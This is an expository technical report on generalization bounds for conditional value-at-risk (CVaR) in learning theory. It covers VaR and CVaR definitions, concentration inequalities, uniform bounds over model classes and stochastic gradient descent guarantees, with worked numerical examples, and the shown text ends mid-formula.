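# Generalization bounds for tail-risk objectives such as conditional value-at-risk

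## What are value-at-risk, CVaR and a generalization bound?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases, such as the worst 5%. It comes from finance, where it measures how much a portfolio stands to lose in bad outcomes. Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of what a finite sample can guarantee about a model's behaviour on new cases. Most of its theorems concern the average loss. Since about 2007, there has also been a smaller literature on similar guarantees for the worst losses, especially CVaR.

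### The average loss and its guarantee

A loss function turns a model's performance on a random case, such as a patient's scan or a user's question, into a number L, with larger numbers being worse. The mean of L over the distribution of possible cases is the true average loss, E[L], or expected risk. Developers can't compute it directly because they don't know that distribution. They have only a sample of n cases, which the theory assumes is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every case comes from the same distribution as future cases and no case affects another. The mean of the n observed losses is the sample average loss, or empirical risk.

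A generalization bound connects the two. It is a statement that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the true risk exceeds the sample risk by no more than a stated margin. A simple one follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For a single model that the developer fixed before seeing the sample, and for losses between 0 and 1,

E[L] ≤ sample average + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

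With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.039. Halving it takes four times as much data, but cutting δ fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001, widens it only to about 0.059. δ is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the inequality fails, whereas the tail fraction α is a share of cases. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, state the classical goal of learning in a closely related form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average loss of the trained model is within some tolerance of the lowest that any model in the class could achieve.

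Picking the model with the lowest sample loss from many candidates tends to select one whose loss is low partly by luck, so the margin for a single fixed model no longer applies. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, name three main ways to handle this. Uniform convergence uses a margin wide enough to hold for every model in the class at once. Stability arguments rely on the trained model changing little when the data change slightly. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a distribution over models and include a penalty that grows with its distance from a prior.

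### Exceedance probability, VaR and CVaR

Suppose a model's loss is 0 in 90% of cases, 0.1 in 9% and 1 in the remaining 1%. Its mean loss is 0.019. A model with a loss of 0.019 in every case has the same mean, so any bound on the mean loss that holds for one model also holds for the other.

Whether an average is an adequate measure of risk depends on the use. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, accepts averages for long-run operations, where gains and losses can cancel, but finds it absurd to require only that a building be safe on average. Planning for the worst case is too strict, since there may be no design that withstands every conceivable storm. In some statistical problems, the worst case also fails to distinguish between models. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared error,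 where the worst possible loss is infinite for every estimate.

The measures in this report lie between those extremes. The exceedance probability is the probability that the loss is above a fixed threshold. In the example, it is 0.10 for a threshold of 0 and 0.01 for a threshold of 0.5. For value-at-risk (VaR), the user fixes a probability α instead, and the VaR is the smallest threshold t for which the probability of a loss above t is at most α. This is the (1 − α)-quantile of the loss. At α = 0.05, the VaR of the example is 0.1, because the loss exceeds 0 in 10% of cases, more than the 5% allowed, but exceeds 0.1 in only 1%.

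Rockafellar has an objection to limits of this type, which is that they leave open whether a violation is an inconvenience or a disaster. The example bears this out. Raise the worst loss from 1 to 10, and the VaR is still 0.1. CVaR does respond. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% with the large loss and another 4% with a loss of 0.1, so that originally

CVaR = (0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.1) / 0.05 = 0.28,

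and after the change it is (0.01 × 10 + 0.04 × 0.1) / 0.05 = 2.08.

Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that VaR estimates are statistically more stable than CVaR estimates because they don't depend on the size of the extreme losses. When the data contain little information about the extremes, CVaR can perform worse than VaR on new data. Much of the theory of CVaR bounds is about how large this disadvantage is.

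### Ties, and CVaR on a sample

People often describe CVaR as the mean loss given that the loss reaches VaR. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it that way, but assumes a loss distribution without jumps and leaves the general case to a later paper. The description fails when losses are tied at VaR. In the example, 10% of cases have a loss of 0.1 or more, twice as many as the worst 5%, and their mean loss is 0.19. Keeping only losses above 0.1 leaves 1% of cases, with a mean of 1. The correct CVaR is 0.28.

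The general definition came in Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. It splits the tied cases, counting just enough of them to bring the tail up to probability α. Here that means four of the nine percentage points that sit at 0.1. An equivalent recipe takes a weighted average of VaR and the mean loss above VaR, in this case 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. How much the shortcut can distort becomes plain when α varies and the losses stay as they were at the start:

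| α | VaR | CVaR | Mean loss given that it reaches VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 0.10 the shortcut gives back the plain average, because every case reaches a VaR of 0. CVaR changes continuously with α, while the other two columns jump. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, derive the continuity from another way of writing CVaR, as the plain average of the VaRs at all levels between 0 and α. (Unequal weights on those levels lead to the wider family of spectral risks.)

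The definition of CVaR has to handle jumps to work on data, because the distribution of any finite sample consists entirely of them. Empirical CVaR is CVaR computed on the sample, roughly the mean of the nα largest observed losses. When nα is not a whole number, the calculation includes a fraction of one loss. For example, with six losses and nα = 2.5, it adds the two largest and half of the third largest, then divides by 2.5. When nα is 1 or less, empirical CVaR is the largest loss in the sample.

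The tail sample size, nα, has the same role for CVaR as n has for averages. If losses lie between 0 and B, changing one of them moves the sample average by at most B/n. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, proves that it can move empirical CVaR by as much as B/(nα), or by B if that is smaller. One data point can therefore affect empirical CVaR up to 1/α times as much as it affects the average. In the running example, a sample of 100 cases has a tail sample size of 5 at α = 0.05. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, the sample contains no loss of 1, and empirical CVaR is then at most 0.1, compared with a true value of 0.28.

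### Two formulas for the same number

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding VaR first and then dealing with the ties. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way round both steps, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula:

CVaR = minimum over η of { η + E[(L − η)₊] / α },

where (L − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold η, or zero if it does not. In the example, η = 0 gives 0.38, η = 0.1 gives 0.28, η = 0.5 gives 0.6 and η = 1 gives 1. The minimum is at VaR, and it is easy to see why. Raising η slightly adds that amount to the first term and takes away P(L > η)/α times as much from the second. This lowers the total as long as more than a fraction α of cases exceed η, and VaR is the point where that stops being true.

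The formula is widely used in the field because it turns an awkward tail mean into an ordinary expectation with one extra number, η, to choose. A learner can minimize over the model and η together. If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), the joint problem is convex too. The formula also holds for neural networks, but their loss is not convex in the parameters.

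The dual representation expresses CVaR as the largest mean loss under any reweighting of the data that multiplies no case's probability by more than 1/α. At α = 0.05 this limit is 20. The worst reweighting in the example raises the share of the large loss from 1% to 20% and puts the other 80% on losses of 0.1, which again gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Restricting the data to any group that makes up at least 5% of the population is also a permitted reweighting, so the group's mean loss is at most 0.28, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it. This guarantee has made CVaR attractive in work on fairness.

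The minimum over thresholds equals the maximum over reweightings. For any threshold η and any permitted weights q, which lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1, the reweighted mean E[qL] equals η + E[q(L − η)]. Neither dropping the cases below η nor giving the cases above η the full weight 1/α can decrease this. Doing both gives the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, so no reweighted mean can be larger than any value of that expression. The two are equal when η is VaR and the weights are 1/α above it and zero below it, with any remaining weight on losses equal to VaR.

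### Coherence

A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four conditions. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, state them for profits, and they are restated here for losses. If one loss is never larger than another, its risk is not larger either. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant multiplies its risk by the same constant. Adding a fixed amount to a loss adds that amount to its risk. The risk of a sum of losses is at most the sum of their risks, a property called sub-additivity.

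VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. A counterexample in Acerbi and Tasche's 2002 paper uses two bonds that never default together. Suppose each loses 100 with probability 3%, and α = 0.05. Each bond alone has a VaR of 0 because its chance of default is below 5%. Together they lose 100 with probability 6%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. The CVaR is 60 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is below the sum of 120. The mean loss, given that the loss is at least VaR, also fails subadditivity, since it is 3 for each bond and 100 for the pair.

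Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call anything without these properties a risk measure. That is strict outside banking, where the argument about spreading risk across a portfolio has less force. For learning theory, the main benefit of these properties is convexity, which follows from sub-additivity and the scaling condition together. VaR is not convex, and it can have many local minima as a function of portfolio positions.

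### Yes-or-no failures

Many losses simply record whether something went wrong. Let L be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For a threshold η between 0 and 1 the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is

η + p(1 − η)/α = p/α + η(1 − p/α).

If p is at most α, the coefficient of η is not negative, so η = 0 is the best choice and CVaR is p/α. If p is larger than α, η = 1 is best and CVaR is 1. Therefore CVaR = min(1, p/α). Mansouri uses the first case, with losses of 0 or B, in a proof about learning from private data.

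For yes-or-no failures rarer than α, CVaR is the failure probability divided by α. At α = 0.05, a failure rate of 1% gives a CVaR of 0.2, and an error of 0.001 in the estimated rate becomes an error of 0.02 in CVaR. Once the rate passes α, CVaR stays at 1, so it is the same for a model that fails 6% of the time and one that fails 60% of the time. CVaR provides information beyond the failure rate only when losses differ in size.

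### From finance to learning theory

In the late 1990s, essentially all banks and their regulators used VaR as their risk measure. In papers published in 1997 and 1999, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath set out conditions for coherence that VaR does not meet. Rockafellar and Uryasev's paper introducing CVaR is dated September 1999. Acerbi and Tasche derived expected shortfall by asking what a portfolio loses on average in its worst cases, and their 2002 paper proved that expected shortfall and CVaR are the same quantity.

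Learning theorists were studying CVaR by the late 2000s. Takeda and Sugiyama showed in 2008 that CVaR underlies the support vector machine, a classifier then in wide use, and Mansouri traces learning methods based on CVaR back at least to Takeda and Kanamori's 2009 work. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, Brown proved the first bounds on the gap between true and empirical CVaR in 2007, for bounded and continuous losses. Those bounds, and most that followed over the next decade, apply to a single fixed loss distribution and do not account for choosing a model from the data.

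## How precisely can the CVaR of one fixed model be estimated?

Brown studied the simplest setting, in which a developer chooses a model, draws n fresh cases and computes the empirical CVaR of the model's losses, which lie between 0 and B. Because the developer chose the model before seeing these cases, no correction for selection is needed and the only uncertainty comes from the random draw. The gap between empirical and true CVaR is then of order B/√(nα). The most obvious argument gives B/(α√n), which is larger by a factor of 1/√α, or ten at α = 0.01.

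### The influence of one data point

The obvious argument starts from the fact that changing one data point moves empirical CVaR by at most B/(nα). This follows from the dual representation, in which empirical CVaR is the largest reweighted mean of the sample over all permitted weights. Changing one loss by at most B moves each of these means by at most B/(nα), so the largest can't move further than that either. Mansouri gives a sample that reaches this limit. If all n losses are zero and one of them rises to B, empirical CVaR goes from 0 to B/(nα), provided nα is at least 1.

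McDiarmid's inequality turns a limit of this kind into a probability. Suppose that changing any one of n independent inputs moves some quantity by at most c. Then the quantity falls more than c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) below its expected value with probability at most δ. Putting in c = B/(nα) gives a margin of

(B/α) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

which is Hoeffding's margin for the average loss, divided by α. Take n = 100,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.05. The margin for the average loss is 0.0039. For CVaR at α = 0.01 it is 0.39, on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1.

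(Strictly, McDiarmid's inequality measures the shortfall from the expected value of empirical CVaR, which can be lower than the true CVaR. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of the whole empirical distribution at once, gives the same margin measured from the true CVaR.)

### The variance of the tail

McDiarmid's inequality allows for all n points having this much influence at once, but in practice most have none. If the tail of the sample starts at a loss of 0.6, changing a loss from 0.02 to 0.03 does not change empirical CVaR. Only about nα points affect it at any one time, and a variance-based argument can use this.

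If the threshold η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, η + E[(L − η)₊]/α, is fixed at the true VaR, the sample estimate of CVaR has a standard deviation of at most B/√(nα). The only random part of the estimate is the average of (L − η)₊ over the n samples. Each term is at most B and is zero unless the loss exceeds VaR, which happens with probability at most α. Its mean square, and therefore its variance, is at most αB². The average of n such terms has a standard deviation of at most B√(α/n), and dividing by α gives the bound.

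Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, supplies the constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample version of the formula at this threshold exceeds the true CVaR by no more than

B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (nα) ) + B ln(1/δ) / (3nα).

In the example, the leading term is 0.077 and the other is 0.001. Empirical CVaR is the minimum of the formula over all thresholds, so it can't be higher than the formula's value at VaR. This bounds the error in one direction, with at most a 5% chance that empirical CVaR is more than 0.078 too high.

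The opposite error is harder to bound. The threshold that minimizes the formula on the sample depends on the data, so Bernstein's inequality for one fixed threshold doesn't cover it. Mansouri uses a version that holds for all thresholds simultaneously. The variance argument still works, because the average of (L − η)₊ at the minimizing threshold is at most αB. If it were larger, the formula would be above B there, and the threshold η = B would give a smaller value. This gives a margin of order B/√(nα) in both directions for every distribution on the interval from 0 to B, though Mansouri leaves the constant unspecified. No other method can improve on this order, as a later section explains.

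Most of the lost precision comes from having 1,000 tail points instead of 100,000. The average of 1,000 losses has a margin of 0.039. The remaining factor of two arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses a variance bound of B²/4, whereas the tail argument allows the equivalent of B². To reduce the leading term for CVaR to 0.0039, the developer would need 40 million cases, 400 times as many as for the average loss.

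### Why empirical CVaR tends to be too low

Empirical CVaR is the minimum over η of the sample version of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For any fixed η, the sample version is an unbiased estimate of the population version, but the minimizing η depends on the sample. The expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values, so empirical CVaR is on average at or below the true CVaR.

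The bias can be large when the tail sample size is small. Suppose the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and failures have probability exactly α = 0.01. The true CVaR is then 1. Empirical CVaR is the number of failures in the sample divided by nα, capped at 1. Samples with fewer than nα failures give estimates below 1, and the cap prevents other samples from offsetting them, so the estimate is too low on average. Its average is about 0.63 for n = 100, 0.88 for n = 1,000 and 0.99 for n = 100,000. In this example the bias shrinks like 1/√(nα), as slowly as the margin does. The bias shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/n, when the loss has a smooth distribution with a positive density around VaR.

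Even when the empirical CVaR has hardly any bias, a single sample can be more likely to give a figure that is too low than one that is too high. In the running example at α = 0.05, the average empirical CVaR for samples of 100 cases is within about 0.001 of the true 0.28. But 37% of samples contain no loss of 1 and give a figure that is far too low, while only 26% contain two or more such losses and usually give 0.46 or higher.

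These are the errors that matter most for safety, since they make the model look better than it is.

### Brown's inequalities and their correction

The two directions of error have had separate histories. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, calls an estimate that is too low an optimistic deviation and one that is too high a pessimistic deviation, and proves an inequality for each. *X-Armed Bandits* (2019), which applies them to a search problem, uses them in this form:

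P(empirical CVaR ≤ CVaR − ε) ≤ 3 exp( −nα(ε/B)² / 5 ),

P(empirical CVaR ≥ CVaR + ε) ≤ exp( −2n(αε/B)² ).

Setting each right-hand side equal to δ and solving gives the margin. For underestimation, the margin is B√(5 ln(3/δ)/(nα)), which has the right dependence on α and comes to 0.14 in the example. For overestimation, α is squared inside the exponential, and the margin is 0.39, the same as from McDiarmid's inequality. Brown describes the overestimation bound as more general, since it applies to a wider class of convex risk measures. That may be why it is loose, because the fact that only a fraction α of cases count can't be used in an argument that covers many risk measures.

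Both inequalities assume i.i.d. losses between known lower and upper limits. The underestimation bound also requires the loss to have a continuous distribution, with no single value that has positive probability. The overestimation bound doesn't, according to a comparison that Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, reproduces from a 2019 paper with Learned-Miller. (Their own bound drops the continuity condition but scales with 1/α. It is more useful for certifying finished models, and a later section covers it.)

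Wang and Gao published the correction in 2010. Mhammedi and colleagues credit them with refining Brown's analysis to obtain the right dependence on α, still for losses bounded above and below. In hindsight, overestimation is the easier direction, because applying Bernstein's inequality at a fixed threshold bounds it in a few lines.

Whether Wang and Gao also needed continuity is less clear. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, observe that the 2010 paper doesn't mention the condition but that its proof appears to require it. They have the same doubt about Kagrecha and colleagues' *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019). That paper contains one of the more usable results, with explicit constants and the right dependence on α in both directions. For losses between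 −b and b, its underestimation bound is

P(empirical CVaR ≤ CVaR − ε) ≤ 3 exp( −nα(ε/b)² / (9 + 1.6ε/b) ).

Losses between 0 and B can be shifted to fit this form, with b = B/2. The margin in the example is then 0.098 for underestimation and, by the companion inequality, 0.103 for overestimation.

A continuity condition would be a serious restriction in practice, because it rules out every yes-or-no loss and graded scores such as 1 to 5. Wang, Kallus and Sun remove it by proving their own concentration results for any bounded variable, continuous or not. The older inequalities can also be freed of the condition by adding to each loss an independent random amount, uniform between 0 and some tiny κ. The new losses have a continuous distribution, and both the true and the empirical CVaR move by at most κ. Since κ can be arbitrarily small, an inequality of this type that holds for all continuous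 bounded losses holds for all bounded losses, with the same constants.

The table compares the margins for n = 100,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.05. The margin for the average loss would be 0.0039 in every row. A margin of 1 or more guarantees nothing, because CVaR can't exceed 1.

| α | nα | Bernstein at VaR, leading term | Kagrecha and colleagues, underestimation | Brown, underestimation | One-data-point argument |
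|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 3.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 39 |

Constants matter at moderate α. At α = 0.1 the crude argument gives a tighter bound than Brown's inequality, which is tighter only below about α = 0.07. For more extreme tails the crude argument is useless, and with ten expected tail points the two underestimation bounds with the right rate are uninformative too.

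The better rate was slow to spread. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) proves a margin of order 1/(α√n), with an extra logarithmic factor, and describes it as the first finite-sample result for CVaR that its authors knew of. The proof applies a general inequality to the expression η + (L − η)₊/α, which can change up to 1/α times as fast as the loss. As with McDiarmid's inequality, the margin keeps the full factor of 1/α because the proof does not account for how rarely the loss exceeds η.

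### A margin that shrinks with CVaR

The margins in the table depend on B, the largest possible loss, and not on the model's actual losses. A model with a CVaR of 0.01 gets the same margin as one with a CVaR of 0.8. This makes the margin wider than necessary when the CVaR is small, because a nonnegative loss with a small mean and a fixed upper limit must also have a small variance. Mhammedi and colleagues prove an inequality that uses this fact, for losses between 0 and 1.

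The method converts CVaR into an ordinary mean by defining a variable Y = qL, where q denotes the weights that achieve the maximum in the dual representation for the true distribution. The mean of Y is the true CVaR, C. Since no weight exceeds 1/α, neither does Y, so its mean square is at most C/α. By Bernstein's inequality, the sample average of Y is then within about √(C/(nα)) of C.

What remains is to connect the sample average of Y with empirical CVaR. The weights average exactly 1 over the true distribution but only approximately 1 over the sample, so they may not be a permitted reweighting of the sample. A second use of Bernstein's inequality shows that they exceed an average of 1 by at most an amount of order 1/√(nα). Scaling them down to compensate changes the result by no more than that proportion. Write x for ln(1/δ)/(nα). With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

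C − empirical CVaR ≤ max{ √(12Cx/5), 3x } + C( √(2x) + x/3 ).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.025, which makes x about 0.0037 in the example with 1,000 expected tail points. The margin is 0.11 if the true CVaR is 0.5, 0.038 if it is 0.1 and 0.012 if it is 0.01. Kagrecha and colleagues' margin of 0.098 is smaller when the CVaR is above about 0.42. Below that, the new inequality gives the smaller margin, by a factor of eight at 0.01. For the smallest values of C, the term 3x dominates and the margin is of order 1/(nα) rather than 1/√(nα), so ten times as much data cuts it by a factor of ten instead of roughly three.

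The right-hand side contains C, which the developer doesn't know. Mhammedi and colleagues provide a lemma for replacing C with the empirical CVaR, which makes the constants slightly larger. Alternatively, the developer can look for the largest C that satisfies the inequality. In the example, the true value is at most about 0.15 if the empirical CVaR is 0.1, and at most about 0.028 if it is 0.01. Kagrecha and colleagues' inequality would give limits of about 0.20 and 0.11.

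## What can be guaranteed for a model chosen by minimizing CVaR?

The margins in the previous section don't apply to a model chosen for its low empirical CVaR, and the error can be large when failures are rare.

Suppose 1,000 models each fail on a random 0.5% of cases, independently of one another, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.01, each has a true CVaR of 0.5. On a sample of 1,000 cases, any one model has only a 0.7% chance of having no failures, and so an empirical CVaR of 0. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 models has no failures is 99.9%. A developer who minimizes empirical CVaR will then choose such a model, whose empirical CVaR is 0.5 too low, while its average loss on the sample is only 0.005 too low.

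### A finite list of candidates

The simplest remedy is the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M candidates, the developer allows each bound a failure probability of δ/M instead of δ. All M bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound for whichever model is chosen in training also holds with at least that probability. Each bound is looser because ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ), but this term grows slowly with M.

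Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, apply this to Brown's two inequalities. For losses between 0 and 1, they obtain, for all M models at once,

CVaR ≤ empirical CVaR + √( 5 ln(6M/δ) / (nα) ),

empirical CVaR ≤ CVaR + (1/α) √( ln(2M/δ) / n ).

The headline result uses the second margin for both directions. For α above about 0.2, the first margin is larger, so the headline result needs a bigger constant there. Using the second margin for both directions also obscures that the first margin, which limits how much worse the model can be than it looks, can be much smaller. With a million models, a million cases, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first margin is 0.096 and the second is 0.42.

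Mansouri removes the asymmetry by applying the variance-based argument for a single model to each candidate in turn. The largest gap between true and empirical CVaR, in either direction, is then on average of order

B √( ln(2M) / (nα) ).

No method can improve on this order either. In the example, the expression is 0.038, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Kagrecha and colleagues' inequality for underestimation has explicit constants. Combined with the union bound, it gives a margin of 0.064, compared with 0.031 for a single model fixed in advance, so choosing among a million models only about doubles the margin. The tail fraction has a larger effect, since the corresponding expression for average losses, √(ln(2M)/n), is 0.0038.

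The chosen model's CVaR may exceed the lowest on the list because the sample may underestimate the chosen model's CVaR or overestimate the best model's. The best model does not depend on the sample, so bounding the second error requires no union bound. In the example, Bernstein's inequality limits that error to about 0.027. Together, the bounds on the two errors put the chosen model's CVaR within about 0.093 of the lowest on the list.

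### Measuring an infinite class

A linear model with real-valued weights has infinitely many settings, so M is infinite and the union bound fails. But models with nearly equal weights have nearly equal losses. A cover is a finite set of models such that every model in the class has losses within ε of one of them, on every possible case. Changing all losses by at most ε changes CVaR by at most ε, so a bound for the cover extends to the whole class if we add 2ε, with no factor of 1/α. Curi and colleagues take ε = 1/√n and replace M with the size of the smallest cover.

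Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a standard bound on the size of a cover for a class with d adjustable parameters. If moving the parameters by some distance changes any loss by at most G times that distance, and the parameters lie in a region of diameter D, a cover needs at most (1 + DG/ε)^d models. The logarithm of this bound is proportional to d, so combining it with Mansouri's argument gives a margin of order B√(d/(nα)), up to a logarithmic factor.

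Richness can also be measured without counting parameters. The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the size of the largest set of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but can't separate any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The pseudo-dimension extends the idea to numerical losses by giving each case its own fixed reference level and recording whether the loss is above or below it.

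Rademacher complexity depends on the data distribution as well as on the class. Toss a fair coin for each of the n cases, giving signs ε₁, …, εₙ equal to +1 or −1, and look for the model whose losses best match them:

R = E[ max over models of (1/n) Σ εᵢLᵢ ].

A class containing a single model has R = 0, because the coin tosses average out. If the class can produce any pattern of losses of 0 and B on the sample, R is B/2, the maximum for losses between 0 and B. For many classical models, R shrinks like 1/√n.

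### The threshold as one more parameter

Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, use Rademacher complexity to bound a family of risks called optimized certainty equivalents, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced in economics. Each has the form

minimum over η of { η + E[φ(L − η)] },

where φ is a convex, nondecreasing function with φ(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (or, if there is a kink, a range of slopes that includes 1). Such a risk equals the average loss plus a penalty for deviating from the best anchor point η. Taking φ(t) = t gives the average loss, and an exponential φ gives the entropic risk, which weights large losses exponentially. CVaR has φ(t) = t₊/α, which turns the expression into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

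The proof reduces CVaR to a problem about averages. Let η̂ be the threshold that minimizes the formula on the sample. The true CVaR is a minimum over thresholds, so it is at most the true formula's value at η̂. Subtracting the empirical CVaR cancels the η̂ that stands alone and leaves

CVaR − empirical CVaR ≤ (1/α) { E[(L − η̂)₊] − sample average of (L − η̂)₊ }.

The right-hand side is the error in an ordinary average. It is enough to bound that error for every pair of model and threshold. If losses lie between 0 and B, the threshold does too.

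A standard result bounds the expected size of the largest error by twice the Rademacher complexity of the functions involved. Lee and colleagues use the contraction principle to relate the complexity of the functions (L − η)₊/α to that of the losses L. Under this principle, applying a function whose slope is at most s multiplies Rademacher complexity by at most s. Here the slope is at most 1/α.

The threshold costs very little. For a pair, the match with the coin tosses splits into the model's own match and η times the average of n random signs. That average has a typical size of 1/√n, so the threshold adds at most B/√n to R. McDiarmid's inequality then turns the expected error into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For every model in the class at once, the gap between true and empirical CVaR is at most

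(1/α) { 2R + B(2 + √ln(2/δ)) / √n }.

The model with the lowest empirical CVaR has a true CVaR within twice this margin of the best in the class. The theorem requires only i.i.d. data and losses between 0 and B. For other optimized certainty equivalents, the steepest slope of φ replaces 1/α, and the bound is useless if φ takes infinite values. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves a similar limit for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting. No finite sample suffices in general if the corresponding utility function is not finite everywhere. CVaR avoids this problem because its utility function is finite everywhere.

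In the example with a million cases, the part of the margin that doesn't involve R is 0.39. A standard estimate of R for a million models brings the total to about 0.92, whereas the union bound gives a margin of 0.064.

### From 1/α to 1/√α

Like the one-data-point argument, the contraction step loses precision because it does not account for how few cases exceed the threshold. A variance-sensitive proof accounts for this and also works for infinite classes.

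The excess (L − η)₊ is a sum of yes-or-no questions. It is the length of the stretch of values t, from η upwards, for which the loss exceeds t. So it is enough to estimate the exceedance probabilities P(L > t). Let d be the VC dimension of the class of all such questions, one for each model and each t. An inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model and every t,

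P(L > t) ≤ p + 2√(pκ/n) + 4κ/n,

where p is the share of the sample with losses above t and κ = d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ). The error is small when p is small, which is exactly the situation in the tail.

Adding up these errors over t, from η̂ to B, bounds the error in the average excess. The sum of √p over that range is at most √(B × sample average of (L − η̂)₊), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sample average is at most αB at the minimizing threshold, as the previous section showed, so the sum is at most B√α. Dividing everything by α gives

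CVaR ≤ empirical CVaR + 2B√(κ/(nα)) + 4Bκ/(nα).

This holds for every model in the class, including the one selected in training. With d = 10 and the other numbers as before, the margin is 0.29. The margin depends on nα in the same way as for a finite list, with κ in place of ln(2M).

### The average loss of a CVaR-trained model

Some developers minimize CVaR because they hope it will also lower the average loss. Since the average is never larger than CVaR, any bound on CVaR covers it, but with the factor of 1/α. Lee and colleagues give a second theorem that mostly avoids this. Let A be the lowest average loss in the class, and σ the standard deviation of the loss of the model that achieves it. The average loss of the CVaR-trained model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

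A + σ/(2α) + 4R + 4B√(ln(3/δ)/n).

This holds because the trained model's sample average is at most its empirical CVaR, which is at most the empirical CVaR of the model with the best average, since training minimized empirical CVaR. No model's CVaR exceeds its average loss by more than σ/(2α). If some model in the class has almost no loss on any case, A and σ are near zero and the tail fraction disappears from the leading terms.

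Otherwise the σ term can be large. With σ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, it is 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The dual representation gives a tighter bound for CVaR, σ√((1 − α)/α), which is about 0.50 for the same values.

The last term of the theorem is also too small when there are few tail points. Suppose n = 1,000, α = 0.001, B = 1 and δ = 0.0001, so that empirical CVaR is the largest loss in the sample. One model has a loss of 1 with probability 0.0000002 and 0 otherwise, and another always has a loss of 0.9. With probability of about 2δ, the rare failure occurs in the sample and training picks the second model. This exceeds the theorem's limit of about 0.68, so the bound fails with probability of about 2δ, when it should fail with probability at most δ. Using the overestimation margin for a single fixed model, of order B/√(nα), fixes the argument. The complexity term R still has no factor of 1/α,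 which is the useful part of the result.

CVaR training can even find the model with the lower average loss from less data than minimizing the average loss requires. Lee and colleagues compare a model whose loss is always 0.5 with one whose loss is 1 with probability slightly above one half and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 55% and n = 100, minimizing the average loss picks the worse model about 18% of the time. Minimizing CVaR at α = 0.5 does so in fewer than one in ten million samples. This happens because minimizing CVaR favors steady losses, so it would still pick the steady model if the probability were 45%, even though the steady model would then have the worse average.

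### Guarantees for gradient descent

The bounds above hold for any training method, but the comparison with the best model in the class assumes that training finds the minimum of empirical CVaR. In *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, Soma and Yoshida (2020) analyse a specific training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each case in the direction that lowers the loss on that case. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, is convex in the parameters and changes by at most G per unit of distance in parameter space, and that the parameters lie in a convex region of diameter D.

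The algorithm treats the threshold as one more parameter and takes one step for each case on the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression. If it uses every case once, each case is fresh when the current model meets it, so the running losses are honest estimates and there is no selection effect to correct. Regret theory limits how far their average can exceed the score of the best fixed model and threshold. The average of all the models visited then has an expected CVaR within

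√(G² + (1 − α)²) × √(D² + 1) / (α√n)

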